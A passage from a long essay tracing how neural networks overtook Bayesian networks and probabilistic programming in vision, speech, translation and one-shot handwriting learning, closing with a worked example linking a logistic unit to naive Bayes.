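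*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) uses the example of a house that suddenly jumps to show why it is hard to infer hidden causes. An earthquake could explain the jump, and so could a truck hitting the house. Both are rare, and equally so, which means that almost certainly exactly one happened and each has a probability of about 50%. But a program that stored only those two numbers would give a 25% chance that both happened and a 25% chance that neither did. In a large network, thousands of hidden causes can depend on each other in this way, and the program has to work out the dependencies again for every training image.

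Hinton and colleagues got round this with a deep belief network, a graphical model made of layers. Arrows run down through the lower layers to the pixels, while the connections between the top two layers have no direction. They trained it one layer at a time:

1. Connect the pixels to a layer of hidden units, with no connections inside either layer. Once the pixels are known, the hidden units are independent of each other, so a program can calculate all their probabilities at once.
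2. Let the hidden units reconstruct each image. Adjust every weight until the two units it connects are on together about as often in the reconstructions as in the real images.
3. Fix these weights, treat the hidden units' values as new data, and train the next layer on them in the same way.

After a slower round of tuning all the layers together, the network misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network trained by backpropagation misread 1.51%, and a support vector machine, then a leading classification method, misread 1.4%. None of these programs used information about which pixels were next to each other. Backpropagation had already reached an error rate of 0.4% with that information and some artificially distorted training images. The result therefore did not prove that graphical models were better, but it did persuade more people that deep networks could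 be trained.

Hinton and colleagues expected generative models to gain ground as computers got faster. A digit's label has ten possible values, so it carries only about 3.3 bits of information, while the image carries far more. A model that has to account for the whole image therefore learns more from each example.

But other researchers mostly used deep belief networks to set the starting weights of ordinary neural networks. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explained that after training a deep belief network, one can "jettison the whole probabilistic framework", keep the weights, and train an ordinary network from them on labelled examples by backpropagation. Even the preliminary training turned out to be optional. On recordings of telephone calls, it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and carefully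 chosen random starting weights gave much of the same benefit.

### Images

The 2012 ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and it made an error if none of them was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winner, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2%.

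The runner-up to AlexNet averaged several classifiers that worked from statistical summaries of hand-designed image features. A small probabilistic model helped produce the summaries, but the system was not a Bayesian network. AlexNet's victory was mainly one of learned features over hand-designed ones.

AlexNet's designers built some knowledge of images into the network. Its first layer detects 96 patterns, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and uses the same weights for a pattern wherever it appears. This takes about 35,000 weights, whereas giving every unit in the layer a separate weight for every input would take about 44 billion. The reduction depends on assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. Yudkowsky had praised Thrun's robot language for the same kind of economy.

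The shortage of information in labels was a problem for AlexNet. With 1,000 categories, each label carries about 10 bits, so the training set supplied some 12 million bits to a network with 60 million weights. Without countermeasures, the network fitted its examples too closely. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random for each example, so that a unit can't rely on particular other units being present. Yudkowsky had distrusted this kind of noise in *Worse Than Random*, but AlexNet overfitted substantially without dropout.

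In a prologue added in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and collaborators on the stated grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about "mysterious" intelligence. The complaint may have been true of AlexNet, but it still recognised far more of the photographs. By 2015, its successors had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

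### Speech

Neural networks replaced the old speech recognisers in two stages. The old systems combined a hidden Markov model, the chain of latent speech sounds described earlier, with Gaussian mixtures. Each mixture was a sum of bell curves that described the measurements a particular sound tended to produce. In the first stage, around 2010, several groups kept the chain but replaced the mixtures with a deep network.

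Researchers used Bayes' theorem to join the two parts. The chain uses the probability of the measurements given each sound, but the network outputs the probability of each sound given the measurements. Dividing the network's output by how common the sound is gives a number proportional to the probability the chain uses. Suppose 40% of all slices are silence and 1% are a rare vowel, and for one slice the network outputs 40% for silence and 10% for the vowel. Dividing gives 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 for silence and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 for the vowel, so the measurements are ten times as likely given the vowel as given silence.

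Hinton and colleagues collected the results from teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM. The figures are the percentage of words wrong, except for Bing, where they are the percentage of sentences with a mistake:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
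| Google voice input | 5,870 (more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The mixtures were a strong baseline because engineers had been refining them for decades. On the telephone calls, a more elaborate mixture system needed 2,000 hours of speech to match what the network achieved with 309.

Tests on a second set of calls show where the improvement came from. The mixtures got 23.6% of the words wrong. A network with one hidden layer, given a single slice of sound, did worse, at 26.0%. Adding five more slices on each side lowered the error rate to 22.4%, and using seven hidden layers lowered it to 17.1%. The hidden Markov model treated neighbouring slices as independent once the speech sound was known, and the network did well partly because it could use what they had in common. By 2016 the best systems got about 6% of the words in these calls wrong, roughly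 the same as professional transcribers. These systems still combined their networks with a hidden Markov model.

The next step was to remove the chain as well. In an "end-to-end" system, one network turns sound into text, and engineers train all of it together. Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues roughly matched the best older systems on TIMIT, a small test of recognising individual speech sounds, in *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014). *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) reported that end-to-end systems were still generally behind on harder tasks.

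*State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that Google trained on 12,500 hours of voice searches. The network got 5.6% of the words wrong in voice searches, compared with 6.7% for Google's conventional system, and 4.1% wrong in dictation, compared with 5.0%. It took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the conventional system's separate models of sounds, pronunciations and word sequences took up 7.2. Both systems also used an 80-gigabyte language model to choose among their best guesses, but without it the network still got 5.8% of the words wrong in voice searches, fewer than the conventional system.

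Companies were slower to switch. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, noted that end-to-end models led most benchmarks, but that a large proportion of commercial products still combined neural networks with hidden Markov models. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, wrote that end-to-end models had become the prominent approach, and estimated that deep learning had cut word errors by more than half in a decade.

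Some of these networks still contain a small graphical model. For example, a speech recogniser might divide a recording of "see" into ten slices and label each one with a letter or a blank. It then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank" becomes "see". The recogniser treats the labelling as a latent variable and adds up the probabilities of all 924 labellings that produce "see", using the same step-by-step method as a hidden Markov model.

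### Outlining objects

In image segmentation, a program labels every pixel, for example as "dog" or "grass". In 2014 Liang-Chieh Chen and colleagues introduced DeepLab, a neural network whose output had blurred edges. They sharpened the edges with a conditional random field, a graphical model without arrows that favours giving the same label to nearby pixels of similar colour. One of the team, Kevin Murphy, had written a well-known textbook on probabilistic machine learning.

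Image segmentation is usually scored by dividing the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap by the total area they cover. The random field raised the score of a basic version of DeepLab from about 60% to 64%. It took half a second per image, compared with an eighth of a second for the network, though only the network ran on a graphics processor. The second version used a deeper network, and the random field added only a little over one percentage point. In 2017 the team dropped it from the third version, which scored about 86% on the standard test, compared with about 80% for the second.

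The case is instructive because the same people tried both methods and had no prejudice against graphical models. As the network improved, it learned most of what the random field had provided.

### Google's translator

The translation system that Yudkowsky discussed with Norvig in 2008 belonged to a tradition that began with Bayes' theorem. To translate an Arabic sentence, a program of this kind looks for the English sentence with the highest value of:

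P(English) × P(Arabic | English)

The first factor is high for fluent English, and the second for English that matches the Arabic. Engineers then found that weighting the factors differently improved the translations, although Bayes' theorem gives no justification for doing so.

Google went further with a model of English that Thorsten Brants and colleagues built from up to two trillion words and described in 2007. If a sequence of five words never occurred in the collection, the program used the score for the last four and multiplied it by 0.4. The resulting scores do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. With a small collection, this method, which the team called "stupid backoff", did worse than a proper probabilistic method, but the difference nearly disappeared as the collection grew. This may have been one of the steps away from Bayes that Norvig had in mind.

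In 2016 Google began replacing the whole system with a neural network that reads a sentence and writes the translation one piece at a time. Human judges rated Chinese-to-English translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The old system averaged 3.7, the network 4.3 and human translators 4.6. Yudkowsky had cited the old translator as a design that was neither logical nor connectionist, but Google replaced it with a connectionist one.

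### Why the networks won

Learned features were probably deep learning's largest advantage. In speech recognition, the older models had even limited the inputs engineers could use. Simple Gaussian mixtures work best when the measurements are roughly independent, so engineers processed the sound to make them so. Neural networks don't need this processing, which had apparently discarded useful information. Hinton and colleagues reported that on the TIMIT benchmark, the best network got 20.7% of the speech sounds wrong when it received less processed sound, and 22.4% with the traditional measurements.

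Engineers can also train a single network directly to reduce errors in the transcript. In a system with separate parts, they may improve the pronunciation model without improving the transcripts. Chiu and colleagues finished by training their network to reduce the expected number of wrong words, which lowered its error rate from 6.7% to 5.8%.

Calculation favoured networks too. In a Bayesian network every table already adds up to 1, but explaining away makes it hard to infer hidden causes. The layers of a deep belief network avoid that difficulty by using connections without arrows, and run into another one. Such a model gives each configuration x an energy E(x), and its probability is:

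P(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible configuration. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, even before counting the hidden units. Nobody can add up that many terms, so training has to rely on approximations.

A network that only classifies images needs a much shorter sum. It gives each category a score s and turns the scores into probabilities:

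P(category) = exp(s for that category) / sum of exp(s) over all categories

AlexNet computes a score for each of 1,000 categories and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all 1,000 results. With only three categories, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network computes its scores in one pass through its layers, without sending messages back and forth until they settle, as some graphical models do. Backpropagation can adjust every weight in the calculation.

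Training a network to make only one kind of prediction gives up some flexibility. The burglar alarm network can estimate the probability of a burglary from a phone call, or of a phone call from a burglary, even when some of the evidence is missing. A network trained only to predict burglaries from phone calls can't do the reverse. But companies that wanted to transcribe speech had one task and millions of examples of it, so they lost little by specialising.

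One pass through a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do well. Hinton and colleagues put the speed-up at ten to a hundred times. But Gaussian mixtures were easier to train on a large cluster of ordinary computers, and in 2012 this was still the networks' biggest disadvantage.

Finally, networks kept improving with more data and computing power, although Yudkowsky had distrusted plans to scale up a method. In a Microsoft experiment on voice search, doubling the labelled speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of sentences transcribed correctly from 69.6% to 71.7%. Adding the extra 24 hours without labels, for use only in the preliminary training, raised it to 69.8%. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs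 and bigger datasets to become available".

### Counting papers

Hao (2019) tried to measure the change for MIT Technology Review in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Hao's team downloaded the abstracts of all papers in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive, up to November 2018 and counted how many mentioned each method. Neural networks competed steadily with Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other approaches through the 1990s and 2000s, then pulled far ahead after 2012.

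The archive section goes back only to 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work, as Hao acknowledged. A method's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers about it rises. For example, a drop from 10% of 500 papers a year to 3% of 3,000 is an increase from 50 papers to 90. Counting abstracts also doesn't measure what people use, because an engineer who puts belief propagation in a phone has no reason to publish a paper about it.

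The article also quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as saying that every decade has had its own favourite technique. On this view, Bayesian networks were the favourite in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s. If so, Bayesian networks were already past their peak when Yudkowsky recommended them in 2008, and deep learning was not the first method to overtake them. The pattern is too neat, since the article also describes two decades of steady competition. Hao used the pattern to suggest that the era of deep learning might soon end, which has not happened.

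### Where graphical models remain

Robots still commonly build maps with factor graphs, graphical models that connect unknown quantities, such as the robot's past positions, to the measurements that constrain them. Suppose a robot's wheels record 10 metres down a corridor and 9.4 metres back, but its camera shows that it has returned to its starting point. The three measurements disagree by 0.6 metres. If they are equally reliable, the best estimate changes each by 0.2 metres, which puts the far end of the corridor at 9.8 metres. A real map may involve many thousands of positions, but each measurement concerns only a few of them, so the calculation stays manageable. A neural network may recognise the starting point, and the factor graph then uses that match to correct the rest of the map.

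Hidden Markov models remain common in biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein shapes, relies on search programs that use these models to find related proteins.

Statisticians use Bayesian models where data are scarce and the size of the uncertainty matters. In the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, 8 people in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. Those 170 cases would have been too few to train a deep network, but the companies' Bayesian analysis gave a 95% probability that the vaccine's efficacy was between 90.3% and 97.6%.

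In robot mapping and error-correcting codes, people already know most of the graph and need to work out what a set of measurements implies. Gradient descent has gone furthest on problems where nobody could write the graph down. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's neural network Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

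## What happened to probabilistic programming?

The builders of Pathfinder, the speech recognisers and Stanley each had to work out inference for their own model. Probabilistic programming was an attempt to do that work once, for every model. A programmer writes a generative model as a program that makes random choices, and general-purpose software does the inference from the observed data.

Medical statisticians in Cambridge began developing a probabilistic programming language called BUGS in 1989, but it could describe only models with a fixed list of variables. *Church* (2008), by Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, introduced a far more general language, named after the logician Alonzo Church. In this language, any program that makes random choices and is certain to finish can serve as a model.

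### A query about two coins

Church has a command called "flip", which returns heads or tails at random. A program that flips two coins defines a probability distribution without listing any probabilities, because running it many times produces each of the four possible results a quarter of the time.

A query adds a condition, such as Goodman and colleagues' example of two coin flips with at least one head. The simplest way to answer the query is to run the program, check the condition, and start again if it fails. Out of 1,000 runs, about 250 give two tails, which the software discards. The first flip is heads in about 500 of the remaining 750, so the probability of heads on the first flip is two thirds. This method, called rejection sampling, takes five lines of Church and gives correct answers for any program whose condition is sometimes met.

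A query can also learn from observations without the programmer writing a separate learning procedure. Suppose nobody knows how often it rains in a town, and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A program can draw a rate at random and use it to decide whether it rains on each of two days. Before any observation, the chance of rain on the second day is one half. If the software keeps only the runs with rain on the first day, high rates are more common among them than low ones, and the chance of rain on the second day rises to two thirds.

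Church can describe models that would be very awkward to draw as a Bayesian network. The number of variables can be random, as in a program that keeps adding objects to a scene until a coin comes up tails. One query can also contain another, which lets a program represent a person reasoning about what someone else believes.

But real data are much more specific than "at least one head". If the condition is that the program exactly reproduces a record of 20 flips, only one run in 2²⁰, or about a million, will satisfy it. A photograph contains far more detail than 20 flips, so rejection sampling would practically never produce a match.

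Goodman and colleagues therefore also offered a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The software records every random choice in a run, redraws one of them, updates whatever depends on it, and decides whether to accept the change. For the 20 flips, this helps only if the programmer loosens the condition so that a closer match scores higher. If the software then rejects every change that makes the match worse, it needs a little over a hundred redraws on average to match all 20. But in some problems, such as guessing a password encoded as 20 flips, a close match is worth no more than a complete miss, and the software again needs about a million attempts.

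Goodman and colleagues admitted that their software was "not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning applications". Mansinghka's MIT doctoral thesis, *Natively Probabilistic Computation* (2009), presented Church together with designs for circuits that compute with random bits. By December 2009 there were enough probabilistic programming languages for a blogger to catalogue them. The post, *List of probabilistic model mini-language toolkits* (2009), predicted that the area would look very different in a few years.

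### What LessWrong made of it

In October 2010 a LessWrong member introduced Church to the site in a post of the same name. The member hoped it would help predict which borrowers would default or where terrorists would strike, and called this kind of inference "the necessary building block of AI". The member explained that Church avoided an exponential amount of computation by drawing samples from a distribution instead of adding up every possibility. By then the founders had already started a company, Navia Systems, to build probabilistic computers.

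That explanation holds for running a model forwards but not for answering queries, where the saved computation goes into runs that are rejected. A commenter who knew the field pointed out that the post had conflated three ideas: a language for writing models, Monte Carlo sampling for answering queries, and hardware suited to sampling. Each could succeed or fail without the others.

Another reader thought that separating the model from the inference "seems like a terrible idea". The reader argued that inference is hopeless unless it exploits a problem's particular features, so researchers write special methods for each problem and often choose a worse model because it allows fast inference. The expert agreed that turning complex models into tractable ones was "mostly an open problem", but still saw two benefits. Programmers could think about a model without worrying about the algorithm, and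 they could get answers from it sooner than if they had to code it by hand, even though the program ran slowly.

A third reader brought up the proofs that inference is hard in general, and the expert replied that the problems people care about may be easier. Someone else was reminded of Thrun's robot language CES and asked how it differed, but nobody answered.

The second reader's objection has held up best. The languages that became widely used were all less general than Church or required the programmer to help with inference.

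### An ear for nuclear tests

In 2005, Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and others published BLOG, a language designed for situations where the number of objects is unknown. Russell later applied this approach to detecting nuclear explosions.

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors. Each one picks up many faint signals a day, and software has to work out which came from the same earthquake or explosion and which were noise. Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth began work on a Bayesian system, NET-VISA, in 2009. It models where events tend to happen, how their waves travel, and how likely each station is to detect an event. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals.

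Such a model has the advantage of treating silence as evidence. Suppose each of six stations has an 80% chance of detecting an event, and a 10% chance of picking up a false signal at the right moment. A detection then multiplies the odds of the event by 8, and a silence multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, five detections raise them to about 33 to 1, or 97%. The sixth station's silence lowers that to about 88%.

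NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the organisation's existing software and found some that human analysts had overlooked. The paper on it won the Mitchell Prize, an award for applied Bayesian work. Sudderth told CBRNE Central, a news site on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, that analysts had "kind of a VISA button" that showed them events the old system might have missed. According to Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022), who work at the organisation, NET-VISA has run there as an additional scanner since January 2018. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* used Chinese and international earthquake catalogues and also found NET-VISA generally better than the old method, though it missed some events that the old method caught.

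NET-VISA had still not replaced the old system by June 2023, when *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reported on tests of the latest version. Part of the reason is caution, since a false alarm or a missed explosion could have diplomatic consequences. NET-VISA is a success for probabilistic modelling but a weaker one for general-purpose inference, because its team wrote an inference algorithm specifically for the task.

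### DARPA, Stan, Pyro and Gen

In 2013, a few months after AlexNet's victory, DARPA started a four-year programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning. The agency hoped to do for machine learning what high-level languages had done for programming, so that non-experts could build learning systems with much less code. It paid for work on several languages, and *Programs and Probability* (Hayes, 2015) introduced the idea to readers of American Scientist. By the time the programme ended in 2017, free software had made neural networks easy for non-experts to train, which met much of the need DARPA had identified.

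The most successful language, Stan, came from statisticians. Andrew Gelman, Bob Carpenter and colleagues at Columbia University released it in 2012. Stan calculates how the posterior probability would change with a small change in each unknown quantity, using much the same backward pass that trains a neural network. A random change to a thousand unknowns at once nearly always makes the fit worse, but these gradients let Stan make large moves that stay among probable values. A reader in the LessWrong thread had mentioned gradient-based methods like this as the promising ones. Stan's main restriction is that every unknown must vary continuously, like a temperature, because a discrete unknown such as a coin flip has no gradient. To include one, a programmer has to write code that sums over its possible values.

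Uber released Pyro, which Goodman helped create, in 2017. It is built on software for neural networks. A programmer writes a model and a second program, called a guide, that estimates the unknown quantities from the data. Pyro uses a form of variational inference that trains the guide by gradient descent. The guide often contains a neural network, which after training can give an approximate answer for a new example almost immediately.

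In 2019, Marco Cusumano-Towner, Mansinghka and others at MIT presented Gen, which lets programmers write part of the inference method themselves. For example, a neural network can estimate the position of a chair from an image, and Gen can then check the estimate against an explicit model of the room and correct it. This is largely a concession to the LessWrong reader's objection, because the person who knows the problem again supplies the method that makes it tractable.

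Scientists now use these languages mostly for problems with limited data and a known structure. In 2020 a group at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate Covid-19 infections in 11 European countries from deaths, when few people could get tested. Deaths lag infections by weeks and only a small share of infections are fatal, and the group wrote both facts explicitly into the model. Ecologists, psychologists and drug researchers use Stan and a similar Python library, PyMC, in the same way. Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet also runs on Stan, so many people have used probabilistic programming without knowing it.

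### Learning a character from one example

The strongest evidence that probabilistic programs could beat neural networks at something people do well came from handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

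Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program chooses some strokes, builds each from simple pen movements, and specifies how they join, for example that the second stroke starts at the end of the first. Running it again with slight variations in the movements produces another example of the same character. To classify an image, BPL does the following:

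1. Find the five most probable drawing programs for the single training image.
2. Adjust each program's movements to fit the new image as well as possible.
3. Score how probable the new image is under the adjusted programs, repeat the comparison in the other direction, and choose the character with the best score.

BPL had first learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually draw. It made errors in 3.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for people. The error rate was 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, and 13.5% for an ordinary image-recognition network. A deep probabilistic model designed for learning from one example had an error rate of 34.8%, so being probabilistic was not enough by itself for good performance. BPL's error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues allowed it only a single stroke for each character.

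BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who compared these with human drawings identified the machine's 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was 49% for new characters invented to suit an alphabet, and 59% when they watched films of the drawing process.

BPL had an advantage in the comparison because it was given more information than the networks. Its makers had built in how pens work and trained it on recordings of pen strokes, while the networks saw only finished images. This was reasonable for a model of human learning, since people also know how pens work. BPL also relied on a search method designed for handwriting, and Lake and colleagues noted that it lacked explicit knowledge of symmetry and parallel lines.

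### The neural networks catch up

Researchers took up Omniglot enthusiastically, but mostly in an easier form. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) found that many groups tested their networks on characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and added rotated characters to the training set. Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier test and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues ran them on the original one. An attention-based network had reached 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, but with rotated and distorted training images. No new system had attempted all five of the original tasks (classification, two kinds of drawing from examples, inventing characters freely, and splitting a character into strokes).

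*Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) then combined the two approaches. It kept a program that draws one stroke at a time, but used neural networks to determine where each stroke starts, what path it follows and when to stop. BPL chooses strokes largely independently, so the characters it generates from scratch often look too simple. The networks take what is already drawn as input, and their characters look more realistic. The combined system did four of the five tasks with much less hand-design, though its classification error was 5.7%.

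A purely neural system beat BPL the next year. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes a network that compares two images part by part, using the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It got 2.5% wrong on the original test without any rotated images. It made no errors when it could also use the fact that each of the 20 test images showed a different character, which BPL had not used.

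The remaining gap was in how much experience each system needed. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues had also tested systems trained on five:

| System | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
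| The same, with rotated characters added | 1.8% | 4.9% |

With five training alphabets, BPL's built-in knowledge of pens gave it an advantage over networks that learned from images alone. But rotating the training characters, which takes a few lines of code and no theory of handwriting, removed nearly all of that advantage.

Passing for human in the drawing tests also turned out to be weak evidence that a machine has learned how people draw. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that Omniglot's volunteers had to copy each character as accurately as possible, so their drawings vary little and a machine can look human without being inventive. In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024), judges could hardly tell a system's characters from human ones, although the system had no training on other alphabets.

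### Lake's turn to neural networks

Lake and colleagues wrote in 2015 that neural networks might meet the challenge if they adopted BPL's principles, one of which was "learning to learn". Lake later tested this idea on language. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

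Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language in which phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. If "mip" means a red circle, "mip tol" means three red circles and "sen" means a blue circle, then "sen tol" should mean three blue circles. People answered new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time. They then trained a standard transformer on a long series of such languages, each with different rules, so that it had to work out the rules from a few examples each time. The transformer answered correctly 82.4% of the time on the language people had seen.

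The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. A better test is how well each model predicts individual human answers. On this test, the transformer tied with a probabilistic program that had been given the correct rules and the same human biases. The transformer did much better when people had to guess the meanings of phrases without any examples, because it could also learn patterns that nobody had written into the program.

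*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) disputes the result, partly on the grounds that the network's weights never change after this training, which makes the method more limited than most forms of learning to learn. The fixed weights alone are not a strong objection, since language models also pick up new tasks from examples without changing their weights. It matters more that the training languages closely resembled the test.

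Lake later went further. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argued that networks now combine ideas and learn quickly enough to undermine the old argument that human thought must use symbols. They still thought symbolic and probabilistic models were useful for describing the problems a mind has to solve. They also noted that networks acquire these abilities from language, code and other data with symbolic structure, and need far more data than people do. Language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns from perhaps 10 to 100 million.

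### Language models that write the programs

Probabilistic programs still have to be written, but language models can now write them. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand and colleagues including Goodman, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, proposed using a language model to translate sentences into Church programs, then running those programs to do the reasoning.

One of their examples was a tug-of-war tournament. In a simplified version, each player is strong or weak with equal probability, a strong player always beats a weak one, and equal players each win half the time. The language model translates "Sam beat Lee" into a condition, and the program calculates that Sam is 75% likely to be strong. If the next sentence is "Lee beat Kim", the probability rises to 83%, although the sentence doesn't mention Sam, because Lee's win makes Sam's win over Lee stronger evidence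 of strength. The language model only has to translate each sentence correctly, because the program does the arithmetic.

The 2023 paper consisted mainly of demonstrations, and people had written much of the background model in advance. Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues removed that help in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). Their system reads a short story about a sporting event, decides which quantities matter, and writes a new program for that story alone. Its answers were closer to people's judgements than the answers its underlying language model gave directly or by reasoning step by step. This supports the method as an account of how people think, but it is weaker evidence that the method gives better answers, because the answers were compared with people's judgements rather than with the truth.

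Other researchers have tried to automate statisticians' work. In 2024, Michael Li, Emily Fox and Goodman described a system in which a language model proposes a statistical model as a program, ordinary inference software fits it to the data, and the language model then criticises the fit and proposes a revised one. The resulting models were about as good as ones designed by human experts. A person can read the finished program, and someone has to check its assumptions. If the language model leaves out the possibility that a strong player has a bad day, the tug-of-war program will still report a precise 83%.

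## How much probability theory survives inside neural networks?

In the tug-of-war system, the neural network only translates sentences, and separate software calculates the probabilities. But a neural network may do something like that calculation itself. Yudkowsky argued in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (February 2008) that any system that reaches true beliefs must do something like it.

His argument came from thermodynamics. Suppose a mind starts with no information about some part of the world and later has 10 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 1,024. In between, it must have encountered evidence and processed at least part of it in the direction Bayes' theorem requires. Otherwise it would have created information from nothing, which he compared to a wheel that keeps turning without a power source. He concluded that such a mind "must be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian".

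Only a system that reliably reached the truth without evidence could refute this claim. Nobody expects to find one, so the claim is safe but not very informative about any particular machine. Calling a thermometer Bayesian because its reading carries information about a room doesn't explain how it works. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point when he wrote that someone who knows that a process is Bayesian, but not how, has "nothing but a password". A riskier claim is that a network's probabilities match those that Bayes' theorem gives for a stated prior and evidence. Researchers can test this wherever they can calculate the correct probabilities.

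### Bleggs and rubes

Yudkowsky had already described a network small enough to check by hand. In *Neural Categories*, he imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object. A typical "blegg" is blue, furry and egg-shaped and contains vanadium, while a typical "rube" is a smooth red cube that contains palladium. He compared two networks for predicting an object's unseen features from the ones seen.

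In the first network, every feature connects directly to every other, and activity passes between them until it settles. This can count the same evidence twice, as Pearl worried that messages could. In the second network, the features connect only to a central unit for the category. A later post, *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, points out that the second network is exactly equivalent to a simple Bayesian method called naive Bayes if it has the right weights and an S-shaped "logistic" response.

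Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common. Of the bleggs, 90% are blue and 80% are furry. Of the rubes, 10% are blue and 20% are furry. By Bayes' theorem, blue multiplies the odds of a blegg by 9 and fur multiplies them by 4, so a blue, furry object is a blegg with odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. If the object is blue but smooth, the odds are 9 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69%.

A logistic unit computes:

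P(blegg) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

Here x₁ is 1 for a blue object and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for fur. The unit adds where Bayes' theorem multiplies, so its weights have to be logarithms. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, derive them. Each weight is the log likelihood ratio for the feature's presence minus the one for its absence. The constant b is the log of the prior odds plus the log likelihood ratios for all the absences:

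w₁ = ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 4.39
w₂ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77
b = ln(1) + ln(0.1 / 0.9) + ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −3.58

With both features, the sum is 3.58 and the unit outputs 97%. With blue alone, the sum is 0.81 and the unit outputs 69%, as before.

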